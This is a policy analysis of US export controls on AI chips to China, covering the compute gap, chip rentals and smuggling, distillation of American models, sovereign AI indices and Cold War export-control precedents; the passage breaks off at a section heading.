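On these assumptions, a laboratory with a quarter of the leader's compute would be about eight months behind, close to the gap CAISI measured for DeepSeek. If the controls had halved its compute, they would account for four of those months. The gap could still have narrowed over the same period if the laboratory's engineers improved or it copied more from American models. Real laboratories won't follow the formula closely, since they can move chips from serving customers to training.

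A proper causal study would compare Chinese developers that lost access to chips with similar ones that kept it. This is difficult because the 2022 rule applied to the whole country at once and because companies hide how they got around it. There appears to be no such estimate for Chinese AI developers. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, but it covers American companies. It concludes that controls "impose significant costs" on the firms that produce the protected technology, which helps estimate the policy's costs but not its benefits. Triolo complains that officials did no cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 rules and still can't say what the rules have slowed. He is a partner at a firm that advises companies on China, but the complaint is fair.

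The most direct evidence of an effect comes from people inside Chinese laboratories, who spoke to Reuters in November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month. It missed the date, and the new limits on rented chips could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. In that case, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), Kimi K4 would not arrive until the middle of 2027.

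If Moonshot is right, its distance from the frontier will look largest just before each release. A laboratory that is four months behind on release day will be ten months behind if it publishes nothing for six months, and 16 months behind if it publishes nothing for a year.

These are forecasts by anonymous insiders, and Moonshot's describes a complete loss of access, whereas the November rule allows small rentals without a licence and larger ones with one. Laboratories may also have an interest in sounding desperate, for instance to persuade Beijing to let them buy more American chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure of up to nine months, only slightly worse than the average since 2023. Scarcity also encourages efficiency. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models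 three or four times as large.

### Rented, smuggled and Chinese-made chips

For most of the past four years, the controls affected the location of Chinese developers' chips more than their access to chips. KIberblick, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. According to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times, a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

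Nobody has published a reliable total for these rentals, but the market's reaction to the new rule may indicate their scale. Asian data centres began approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November, according to The Business Times. This 7% fall could have other causes, such as new data centres opening, but if the rule caused it, Chinese customers must have been a noticeable part of the market.

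The gap measured between 2022 and 2026 reflects controls with a large loophole, so it is weak evidence of what tight controls would do. The November 2026 rule closed most of that loophole, but its effect on models won't be clear until well into 2027.

Smuggling is even harder to measure, because smugglers try to leave no records. It probably suits small buyers best. A PLA laboratory that wants sixteen H100s can get them from a trader, but a developer that wants 50,000 also needs a large building, a power supply and years of maintenance, which are hard to hide and hard to arrange without the manufacturer's help. Smuggling may therefore matter more for military uses that need few chips than for training large models such as Kimi.

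China is also making more chips of its own. Triolo argues that the controls demonstrably sped this up, because companies that could no longer count on American chips and machines bought from Chinese suppliers instead, and the state coordinated investment. Some Chinese makers of chipmaking tools now compete with American ones abroad. But Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, so the controls can explain only part of its growth.

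The quantities are still modest by American standards. If Huawei makes 750,000 AI chips in 2026, and two or three of them do the work of one Nvidia chip, its output equals 250,000 to 375,000 Nvidia chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 550,000. Huawei isn't China's only chipmaker, but the comparison suggests that domestic production will not replace rented chips quickly. The controls constrain China most in the years before its factories catch up, but they also give Chinese chipmakers a reason to catch up faster.

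### Learning from American models

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, lets a developer gain some of the value of the compute that went into an American model without having American chips. The chip rules don't restrict this. The Reuters story *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated distillation methods.

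People disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has a motive to attribute China's progress to copying, and the other two have a motive to play that down.

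The effects of American companies' moves to block distillation are more informative. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay to GLM-5.5 partly to increasingly effective safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports, in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, that Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Both cases suggest that distillation is quite valuable to Chinese developers, and Moonshot's also suggests that one or two companies can't stop it on their own.

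Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder, a technology news site, saw the poor results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking tests as further support for the allegation. The inference has some logic, since a student model can't learn from answers that its teacher refuses to give, and American models refuse many requests about hacking. But only a few months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks, so any handicap did not last.

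tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. They want to know whether China would catch up if American developers slowed down for the sake of safety. The more of China's progress is derived, the more it would slow down as well. The same division matters for export controls. If most of China's progress is copied, a seven-month gap largely measures how long copying takes, and protecting the outputs of American models might widen it more than another chip rule would.

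### Why Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200

When Washington opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the chips. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, it wanted to push demand towards Chinese chips, even though the H200 was better than anything the laboratories could buy at home.

A chipmaker needs customers to pay for its next design and find faults in its software. Chinese developers were used to Nvidia's software, and buying H200s would have given them more reason not to learn Huawei's. Beijing had also seen how unreliable American permission could be when Washington restricted the H20 in 2025 and then began to license it a few months later. A laboratory that built its next data centre around the H200 would have risked a similar change in policy.

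The American conditions on the sales were also an obstacle. Triolo writes that because of them, officials had approved no exports by late February. Few H200s could therefore have reached China in early 2026, whatever Beijing wanted. Still, China's chip shortage was partly the result of Chinese industrial policy, not only of American controls.

China's refusal of the H200 is weaker evidence of its AI ambitions than Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest. They take it as the clearest sign that China is not in an all-out sprint towards artificial general intelligence, since a country in such a sprint would not turn down the better chip. But while Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, refusing the H200 at home did them fairly little harm. The refusal became more harmful when the November rule took effect. If Beijing keeps discouraging purchases in 2027 while Z.ai and Moonshot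 miss their release dates because they lack compute, the argument will be much stronger.

China has also built its own export controls. In April 2025 it began to require licences to export seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, and in October it extended these controls but later suspended the extension. Triolo notes that all American missile guidance systems contain such magnets. He blames the chip controls for China's restrictions, but China imposed the April restrictions two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so the trade war was probably at least as important.

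### Has China used less AI?

China has 700 million users of generative AI, but without the controls it might have had more, or the same users might have done more with it. The number of users therefore doesn't show that the controls failed to slow adoption, just as a narrowing gap doesn't show that they failed to slow research.

Chinese companies could freely buy the H20 for inference until April 2025, so there was little reason to expect the controls to slow adoption before then. The policy began to seriously restrict inference only after that, just as reasoning models and agents were raising demand for it. The rationing and higher prices at Chinese providers in 2026 are the best evidence that adoption is now being slowed, and they probably affect heavy uses such as agents more than ordinary chat. Nobody has worked out how much of this comes from American rules and how much from Beijing's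 attitude to the H200.

Token counts would be a better measure than user counts because they record how much work the models do. Yang uses them to trace China's AI development in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, noting that Chinese models passed American ones in weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a model-switching service, in the first two weeks of March 2026. But those figures show where the models were made, not where people used them. Liao reports in *China AI System #4* that customers billed in mainland China accounted for only 6% of tokens in a large OpenRouter study, a smaller share than customers in Singapore. Chinese models can therefore be widely used on OpenRouter even if Chinese factories use hardly any AI.

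### Other countries and access that can be revoked

The June 2026 order that made Anthropic switch off two models affected governments that had never been the target of American controls. Woodward and Rogoyski, who teach at the University of Surrey, argue that it confirmed what other countries had suspected, that Washington can withdraw a frontier model within days, without published criteria and without sparing allies. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners for the more specialised model, so Washington can also restore access selectively and ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States.

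Woodward and Rogoyski's best historical parallel is satellite navigation. The United States used to deliberately degrade the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, built their own systems, and together they spent tens of billions of dollars. But a navigation system remains useful for years once it is built, whereas the cost of training a leading AI model has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to an independent frontier model.

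One proposal is that other governments settle for a fallback. They would store the weights of a good open-weight model, keep enough chips at home to run it, and practise switching to it in case an American service disappears. The estimated cost is tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Britain is spending in roughly this way. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

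One objection is that June may have been an aberration, since Washington restored general access within weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works. That seems right, though the drawbacks of this first use may also make officials more careful.

A country that adopts a Chinese model to escape one kind of American control still depends on chips that Washington can restrict. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, and outside China those chips are mostly American. Beijing could also stop publishing its best models, and in July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

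Governments worried about American control still buy mostly from American companies, presumably because the alternatives are worse or don't exist. About 70% of the national projects in the CNAS index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

### Does denial push buyers to Chinese models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser think it does, and they cite three events after the June order that they say were not coincidental. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and use freely, and advertised it as borderless. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, then promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls.

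The advertising was surely a response to the order, but the models can't have been, because training a model takes longer than a day. Singapore and the Emirates are also weak examples, since the article doesn't show that they chose Qwen because they had lost, or feared losing, access to an American model. Qwen is free, and a government can adapt it to its own language, which would be reason enough to choose it.

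Their main statistic concerns OpenRouter. They write that Chinese open-weight models received under 2% of its traffic at the end of 2024 but most of it by 2026, with a share of about 61% among the leading models. The second figure seems to come from a single week early in 2026, when, according to Dataconomy, Chinese models processed 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens used by the ten most popular models. The 61% is therefore a share of the top ten models' traffic, while the figure of under 2% is a share of all traffic, so the two aren't directly comparable.

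OpenRouter's own study of 100 trillion tokens gives a more consistent series, which still shows very fast growth. According to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, Chinese open-weight models' share of usage rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13% for the year.

But OpenRouter covers only part of the world market. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT's own app and companies that buy directly from Anthropic. Its customers are developers who like to switch between models and compare prices, which favours cheap newcomers. Most of the traffic is programming and creative writing, according to a16z, an American venture capital firm. Counting tokens also exaggerates the importance of agents, because one program that rereads its files all night can use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions.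 And the ranking is unstable. In the week when the 61% figure was measured, use of the leading model, MiniMax M2.5, nearly tripled, while use of Kimi K2.5 fell by 20%.

The larger problem for their claim is that, by Liao's figures, 47% of the tokens in the OpenRouter study were billed in the United States, where nobody had lost access to anything. The growth in 2025 and the 61% week also came before the June order. Price explains the demand better than lost access does. Kimi K3, for instance, cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8 when it placed above it in Arena's text ranking. American start-ups also seem to choose on price. In a survey cited by a trade group that opposes restrictions on open models, nearly half of the responding founders from the start-up programme Y Combinator ran most of their live services on open-weight models, mainly on their own hardware or that of American providers.

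## Could a government measure another actor's absorptive capacity, or withhold it?

Officials who want to limit a rival's supply of chips can count them and block their shipment. To base export controls on absorptive capacity, they would need similar ways to measure and restrict a rival's engineers, records and working habits. These may well matter more than chips for fielding AI, but a foreign government may not be able to control them.

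### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute has four features that other inputs to AI lack. Large clusters are detectable. By the paper's figures, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, so they need a big building, heavy cooling and a strong connection to the grid. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and a chip busy with one job can't do another. It is quantifiable, because chips have specifications that officials can add up, as they do with total processing performance (TPP). Finally, few companies supply it, and a single manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

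Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold, because anyone can copy them almost for free once they are published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Talent is hard to measure. Citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and vary by field. Civil liberties also limit how a democratic government may control people, though it can still grant or refuse visas.

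These advantages are smaller when the user is smaller. Sastry and colleagues cite 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight chips. At that rate, the sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025 would draw about 20 kilowatts, which nobody would notice from outside the building. Even 760 H100s, the number that triggers the November 2026 rule on rented chips, would draw about a megawatt, less than many ordinary factories use.

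Inspectors can also be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to prosecutors, the group set out non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers, and one man posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. The paper still rates on-site inspections as highly effective, but it rates the effectiveness of checks on what customers do with their chips as only low to medium. It also describes BIS as short of money and modern software, problems that the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully fix.

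The concentration of suppliers may not last either, so although compute is easier to control than the alternatives, that may be temporary. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which a few companies dominate chipmaking is getting shorter, while some proposed devices for monitoring chips need years of development.

### The same tests for skills, data and organisation

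Sastry and colleagues compare compute mainly with data, algorithms and talent. The table applies their four tests to the parts of absorptive capacity. The entries are judgements because nobody has measured them.

| Input | Can outsiders see it? | Can they keep it from a rival? | Can they measure it? | Do a few suppliers control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, in large clusters | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for now |
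| Skilled people | Partly, through degrees, papers and job advertisements | Only a few of them | Badly | No |
| Data | Seldom | Only before someone copies it | Its size, but hardly its usefulness | For some kinds |
| Integration services | Often, through contracts | Where the rival hires foreign firms | Roughly, by contract value | In some countries, but not in China |
| Organisation | Rarely | No | No | No, each organisation makes its own |

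Much of China's skill in using AI is home-grown. In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, his testimony to a US congressional commission after the October 2022 controls, Greg Allen points to domestic surveillance. A generation of Chinese officials learned to run large AI programmes by deploying face and voice recognition, above all in Xinjiang, and companies such as iFlytek and SenseTime gained operating experience too. Washington could have denied these programmes some of their chips, but it had no way to stop the officials and companies from learning as they ran them, and it can't take that experience back now.

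Data raises a different difficulty because a dataset useful for one task may be worthless for another. Allen notes that labelled satellite photographs help to train software that reads satellite photographs, but not software that guides a missile. China's huge stock of surveillance footage therefore gives its armed forces little help with underwater navigation. The data they lack would come mostly from their own exercises and from encounters with foreign forces. The US Navy can withhold some of the data from encounters by keeping its ships and their signals away from Chinese sensors, but this is ordinary military secrecy and doesn't involve export controls.

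Integration services look more promising, because identifiable companies sell them under contract. According to figures in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, about half of the government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China have a known American partner. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government AI cloud runs on Oracle's cloud service and Nvidia's chips, and the consultancy Deloitte is implementing it. If Washington ordered these companies to leave, the project would probably stall.

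But Abu Dhabi is a partner of the United States. China, the main target of the controls, has its own cloud companies, consultants and software firms. The United States therefore has the most leverage over integration in the countries where it has the least reason to use it. Even in friendlier countries that leverage may be weakening, since the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% over a few months in 2026.

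Organisation fails all four tests. Allen gives the example of stealth aircraft, which depended on work that the Soviet physicist Petr Ufimtsev published in 1962. An English translation appeared in 1971, and the first American stealth fighter, the F-117, flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983. The Soviet Union had Ufimtsev's work nine years before the translation appeared and later tried hard to copy the American aircraft, but never fielded one. Moscow could perhaps have kept the paper secret, but it could not have withheld the American laboratories, factories and test programmes that turned it into an aircraft.

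### Three indices and three different Indias

A government that can't withhold absorptive capacity might still want to measure it, for example to decide which buyers need a licence. Several organisations publish national scores that seem like a starting point.

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* scores 174 economies from 0 to 1 on how ready they are to adopt AI. It averages four components: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. The indicators include science graduates and secure internet servers, but also fixed telephone lines, tariffs and the reliability of the post. The IMF reasons that a reliable postal service depends on good logistics and skilled workers, which AI also requires.

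CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) uses a narrower count, limited to projects with material government support, a stated national purpose and a substantial investment in AI infrastructure, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. The index held 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

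Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool leans towards research and investment. Its 2024 edition used 42 indicators, including AI journal articles, total private investment and AI laws passed, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024).

India's position depends almost entirely on which of these measures is used. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* puts it 72nd on the IMF index. It has more projects than any other country in the CNAS index. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* puts it third on the Stanford tool.

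| Index | What it mainly counts | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | General conditions for adopting AI, with data as of 2023 | 72nd | 31st |
| CNAS | Government-backed AI projects since December 2022 | 1st, with 11 projects | Not included |
| Stanford, 2025 | Research, investment, talent and related activity | 3rd | 2nd |

All three results can be right. The IMF mostly uses averages and percentages, so hundreds of millions of Indians with little schooling or no fast internet pull the score down. Stanford includes some national totals, which favour a country with 1.4 billion people. For a military buyer, the total may be the better guide, because an army needs a certain number of good engineers, whatever their share of the population. But neither figure shows whether those engineers work for the army.

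Even in the CNAS index, the leader depends on the measure. India has the most projects, while the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed spending.

Taiwan is also hard to assess. It scored 0.67 when the IMF released the index, according to DP Tribune's *US tops world ratings for AI preparedness*. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the score because it had less than a quarter of the data it needed on Taiwan's digital infrastructure. CNAS, by contrast, names Taiwan as one of a handful of places with working government programmes in compute, models and data. An official could not learn from either result that Taiwan's armed forces had barely begun to adopt AI.

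### Could an index decide who needs a licence?

The IMF advises against using its index to rank countries. Several indicators come from opinion surveys, and the IMF cautions that nobody yet knows exactly which institutions an economy needs to adopt AI widely. It built the index to help governments see where they could improve, and using it for export licensing would mean relying on it much more heavily than it was designed for.

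The arithmetic would cause trouble as well. The IMF converts each indicator to a scale on which the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

A country's score on the index depends on other countries' figures as well as its own. If the leading country has 50 broadband subscriptions per 100 people and the last has none, a country with 30 scores 0.60. If the leader then rises to 60, that country's score falls to 0.50, even though its own broadband hasn't changed. Under a licensing rule tied to the index, a buyer could cross the threshold because of broadband in a country that had nothing to do with the sale. A rule based on TPP avoids this problem, because a chip's TPP doesn't change when someone else builds a faster one.

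The index's content is an even bigger problem for military purposes. It includes "voice and accountability", a measure of political freedom, so jailing journalists lowers a government's score even if its air-defence software is excellent. Iran and Bangladesh both scored 0.38, so an official who used the index to judge military risk would treat them alike, even though Iran designs and exports attack drones. The World Bank observes that high-income countries dominate the top of the index, so a threshold based on it would largely sort buyers by wealth.

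CNAS's index could not support a threshold for China because it leaves China out. It also excludes governments' purchases of ready-made AI services for routine use, which are often the quickest way to get AI into offices. A ministry that bought 10,000 subscriptions and retrained its staff would add nothing to its country's total, while a planned computing cluster could count before anyone had installed a chip. This choice of what to count makes sense for CNAS's purpose, which was to track efforts to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

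Stanford's tool lets users change the weight of each indicator, according to Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*. This is useful for research, but two officials with different priorities could reach opposite verdicts on the same buyer. Stanford also cut its scoring indicators from 42 to 23 in 2025, as AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports. China scored 36.95 that year, 47% of the American score of 78.6, but on the IMF's index it scores about 83% of the American figure. If a rule set its threshold at half the American score, China would fall below it on Stanford's index and above it on the IMF's.

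Any such measure would also be easier to manipulate than a chip threshold. Companies already design products around chip thresholds, but when Nvidia did so with the A800 and H20, it had to sell China chips that were worse in some respect. A buyer could make itself look less or more capable just by changing its answers on a form.

Intelligence agencies presumably know more than public indices show. They might learn from contracts, exercises and intercepted messages that a particular brigade uses AI well. This knowledge could help officials decide a single export application, but it would go out of date as people left the brigade, and officials could hardly publish it as a rule for exporters to follow.

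### Existing rules on people and data

American rules already restrict some transfers of know-how and data, so absorptive capacity is not wholly outside the law's reach.

The deemed export rule treats sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A chip designer in California may therefore need a licence before showing certain design files to a Chinese engineer in the next office. The rule exempts permanent residents, published information, ordinary university teaching and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists normally publish.

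Those exemptions cover most of what someone needs to know to put AI to use. Courses and public documentation teach people to clean a database, connect a model to it and test the result. BIS could extend the rule to cover more of this work, but much of the harm would fall on the United States, because foreign engineers add to American absorptive capacity while they work in the country. In 1950 American officials took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

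Limits on support by "US persons" go further, since they cover what Americans do even when no controlled item is transferred. Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to help certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. This rule made American toolmakers withdraw their service engineers. It controlled know-how and had an immediate effect, because chipmaking machines need regular expert servicing that only a few companies can provide.

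So a government can withhold some skills as well as objects, if few people have those skills. It can control skill in maintaining a chipmaking machine because few people outside a handful of firms have it, but skill in connecting a language model to a warehouse database is already common in China. In 2024 BIS proposed extending the limits to support for foreign military and intelligence users, which would come closer to controlling integration. This would stop an American consultant from improving a PLA supply system, though the PLA rarely needs American consultants for that work.

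The Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data, in force since April 2025, bars or restricts deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. It covers human genomes from more than 100 people, precise location data from more than 1,000 devices, and health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. One of officials' worries was that a foreign state could use such data to develop AI.

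The rule shows that a government can set a numerical limit for data. The rule could hamper some uses, such as a medical model trained on genomes or software that tracks American soldiers through their phones. But it doesn't affect the paper records and incompatible systems that Chinese officers complain about. Whether those problems get fixed depends on the PLA alone.

### Too many suppliers to list

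If Washington can't withhold integration by keeping Americans away, it might try to punish the Chinese companies that do the work or cut off their supplies. BIS's Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive American items. Officials would have to identify the PLA's integrators before they could add them to the list.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 different organisations. About 2,200 others bid without success, and the true number is higher because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders.

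The contracts were spread across many suppliers. The 25 most successful organisations won 23% of them, and the 174 that won at least three took 45%. If BIS had listed all 174, it would still have missed the suppliers of more than half the contracts. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 were firms that reported no state ownership. Two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010, and nearly all the companies with less than $10 million in registered capital were among them. The great majority were not under American sanctions.

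Some suppliers would have been hard to identify in advance. An Australian institute that tracks Chinese universities' military ties had rated East China Normal University low risk, yet the university won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned platforms interpret their surroundings. A list broad enough to include every such supplier would also restrict much civilian teaching and research.

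The task looks easier when measured by the value of contracts rather than their number. About 40 state-owned companies among the repeat winners took $242.9 million, or at least 45% of the value disclosed in the notices. Their contracts were worth, on average, more than four times as much as those of the firms without reported state ownership. A short list of state-owned defence companies would therefore cover many of the largest public projects.

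But being on the list doesn't stop a company from working for the PLA. The 54th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, is on the Entity List and won seven of the contracts. BIS listed iFlytek in 2019, and in 2021 the company reportedly sold its shares in a subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. iFlytek Digital then won 20 PLA contracts in two years, more than any other firm that reported no state ownership. The listing may have made American parts harder to get, but a translation system that Chinese engineers build from Chinese software may need few of them.

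A new company can also replace one that BIS has listed. Former American officials told Allen and his colleagues that the Russian and Chinese militaries need only days to set up a shell company to buy American technology, while investigators may need years to expose it.

The CSET figures are an imperfect count of integrators. McFaul and colleagues saw only public notices, and they counted drones, virtual-reality equipment and data collection as AI-related, so some of the 1,560 did no integration. Classified work may go to a smaller and more stable group of companies, which would be no easier for outsiders to find.

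For chips, BIS avoids most of this problem by requiring licences for every company headquartered in China, so it doesn't have to decide which of 1,560 suppliers are competent.

### Know-how and the Soviet Union

The US government has tried before to focus its export controls on know-how. A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (1976), led by the Texas Instruments executive Fred Bucy, concluded that control of design and manufacturing know-how was "absolutely vital" to American technological superiority. A Soviet engineer might learn little from a finished product about how to make another, so the task force worried more about complete factories, joint ventures and training, in which Western experts worked with the buyer until the buyer could do the job alone. It recommended strict controls on these transfers and lighter ones on many finished products.

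Congress adopted much of this thinking in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the Pentagon to list militarily critical technologies. The list grew to cover many goods and technologies, and officials began to restrict the exchange of scientific ideas as well as equipment, over the objections of universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 1982 that open university research had contributed little to Soviet military gains compared with other channels. In 1985 the Reagan administration decided to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, a policy that survives in that research's exemption from the deemed-export rule.

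The Bucy report is a better precedent for controlling chipmaking know-how than for controlling the use of AI. In the 1970s, a Soviet ministry that wanted a modern factory had to sign a large contract with one of a few Western companies, and officials could block the contract. But a Chinese ministry can use a language model by downloading one and hiring a local firm.

Congress also asked how well the Soviet Union could use the technology it bought. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs and the Senate Commerce Committee requested *Technology and East-West Trade* from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology and generally set out options without recommending one. The study weighed the economic, political and military benefits and drawbacks of East-West trade. It appeared in November 1979, about two months after the new export law. When that law was due to expire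 in 1983, two senators requested an update to help Congress decide whether to renew or amend it. Neither version led to a licensing test based on Soviet absorptive capacity.

The study's chapter on the Soviet Union begins its history with Peter the Great, who invited foreigners to settle in Russia in 1702 and imported their know-how. He created a relatively competitive military sector on what the Office of Technology Assessment calls "narrow premises". *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a 1981 RAND study, describes a modern version of the same pattern. Importing advanced technology did not by itself make the Soviet Union an independent innovator, but Soviet organisations benefited more from foreign technology where their own skills were already strong, notably in the military.

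A national average would have hidden the strength of the Soviet military sector. An American official who rated Soviet absorptive capacity by the country's shops and civilian factories would have judged it poor, and might have approved a sale of technology to a missile laboratory that could make excellent use of it. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) described the Soviet Union as "very successful" at obtaining Western technology for priority military needs, by legal and illegal means. Moscow concentrated its technology collection and its best engineers on the same sectors.

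### Thresholds for supercomputers

The closest precedent for controls on AI chips comes from the 1990s, when the United States licensed exports of powerful computers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary computers were improving so fast that any fixed limit soon covered machines on sale almost everywhere.

In a 1995 Stanford University study, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart proposed a way to choose the limit. The lowest sensible threshold was the power of the best computer that buyers could obtain whatever the US government did, because it was small, cheap and sold through many dealers. The highest was the computing power required for important military work, such as designing weapons or breaking codes. Controls made sense only while that work required more power than buyers could obtain anyway, and only against countries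 with the skills to do it. Goodman and his colleagues judged that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that the figure would reach about 7,000 by 1997.

The Clinton administration relied on the study when it relaxed the rules. From January 1996, American companies could sell computers without an individual licence to buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India, up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 MTOPS for military ones. The seller had to work out which kind of buyer it had. Later that year Silicon Graphics sold four machines to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded by requiring companies to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries. The threshold kept rising, and by early 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS.

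The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, criticised the Stanford study in 1998. The government had asked for an assessment of whether countries of concern could actually use such computers for military purposes, but the study did not provide one. Its principal author told the auditors that the government did not have enough data for one.

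## What would controls guided by absorptive capacity look like?

Officials can take a rival's absorptive capacity into account even if they can't measure it. They can ask whether the rival mainly lacks chips or people who can use them, and the answer may change what they withhold, how much they sell and whom they refuse. Current proposals fall into roughly five designs. A government can keep the best technology from rivals, focus on adoption at home, limit the total compute an actor can use, target particular users, or equip its partners. The United States already does a little of each.

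### Withholding the best chips

In its 2025 comment on the AI Diffusion Rule, Anthropic urged the Commerce Department to keep and strengthen the rule. Such controls are meant to keep rivals below a ceiling on chip performance so that they cannot train models as good as the best American ones. Anthropic's case rests partly on China's absorptive capacity, since it calls compute the major bottleneck on the people, technology and physical capital that China is putting into AI. If that is right, China's engineers are a reason to control chips more tightly, because they would make good use of any that got through.

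According to Epoch AI figures cited in the comment, Chinese developers were on course until late 2021 to match American ones in training compute. After that, American developers increased their training compute about fivefold each year and Chinese developers about threefold, so the ratio between them grew by about two-thirds a year. But the Chinese slowdown began almost a year before the United States first restricted AI chips in October 2022, so the controls can't have started it, though they may have prolonged it.

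The main weakness is that a ceiling on each chip limits training more than everyday use. Chips that run separate copies of a finished model for different users don't need to exchange data, as chips in a training cluster do, so a buyer can make up for weak chips by using more of them. Triolo argues that Chinese firms can get "good enough" results from larger numbers of chips that fall below the American thresholds. They would pay more for electricity, since by Anthropic's figures Huawei's Ascend 910C uses about twice as much power as Nvidia's GB200 for the same work. That expense is not much of a barrier for a country with plenty of electricity.

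### A ceiling that rises with the frontier

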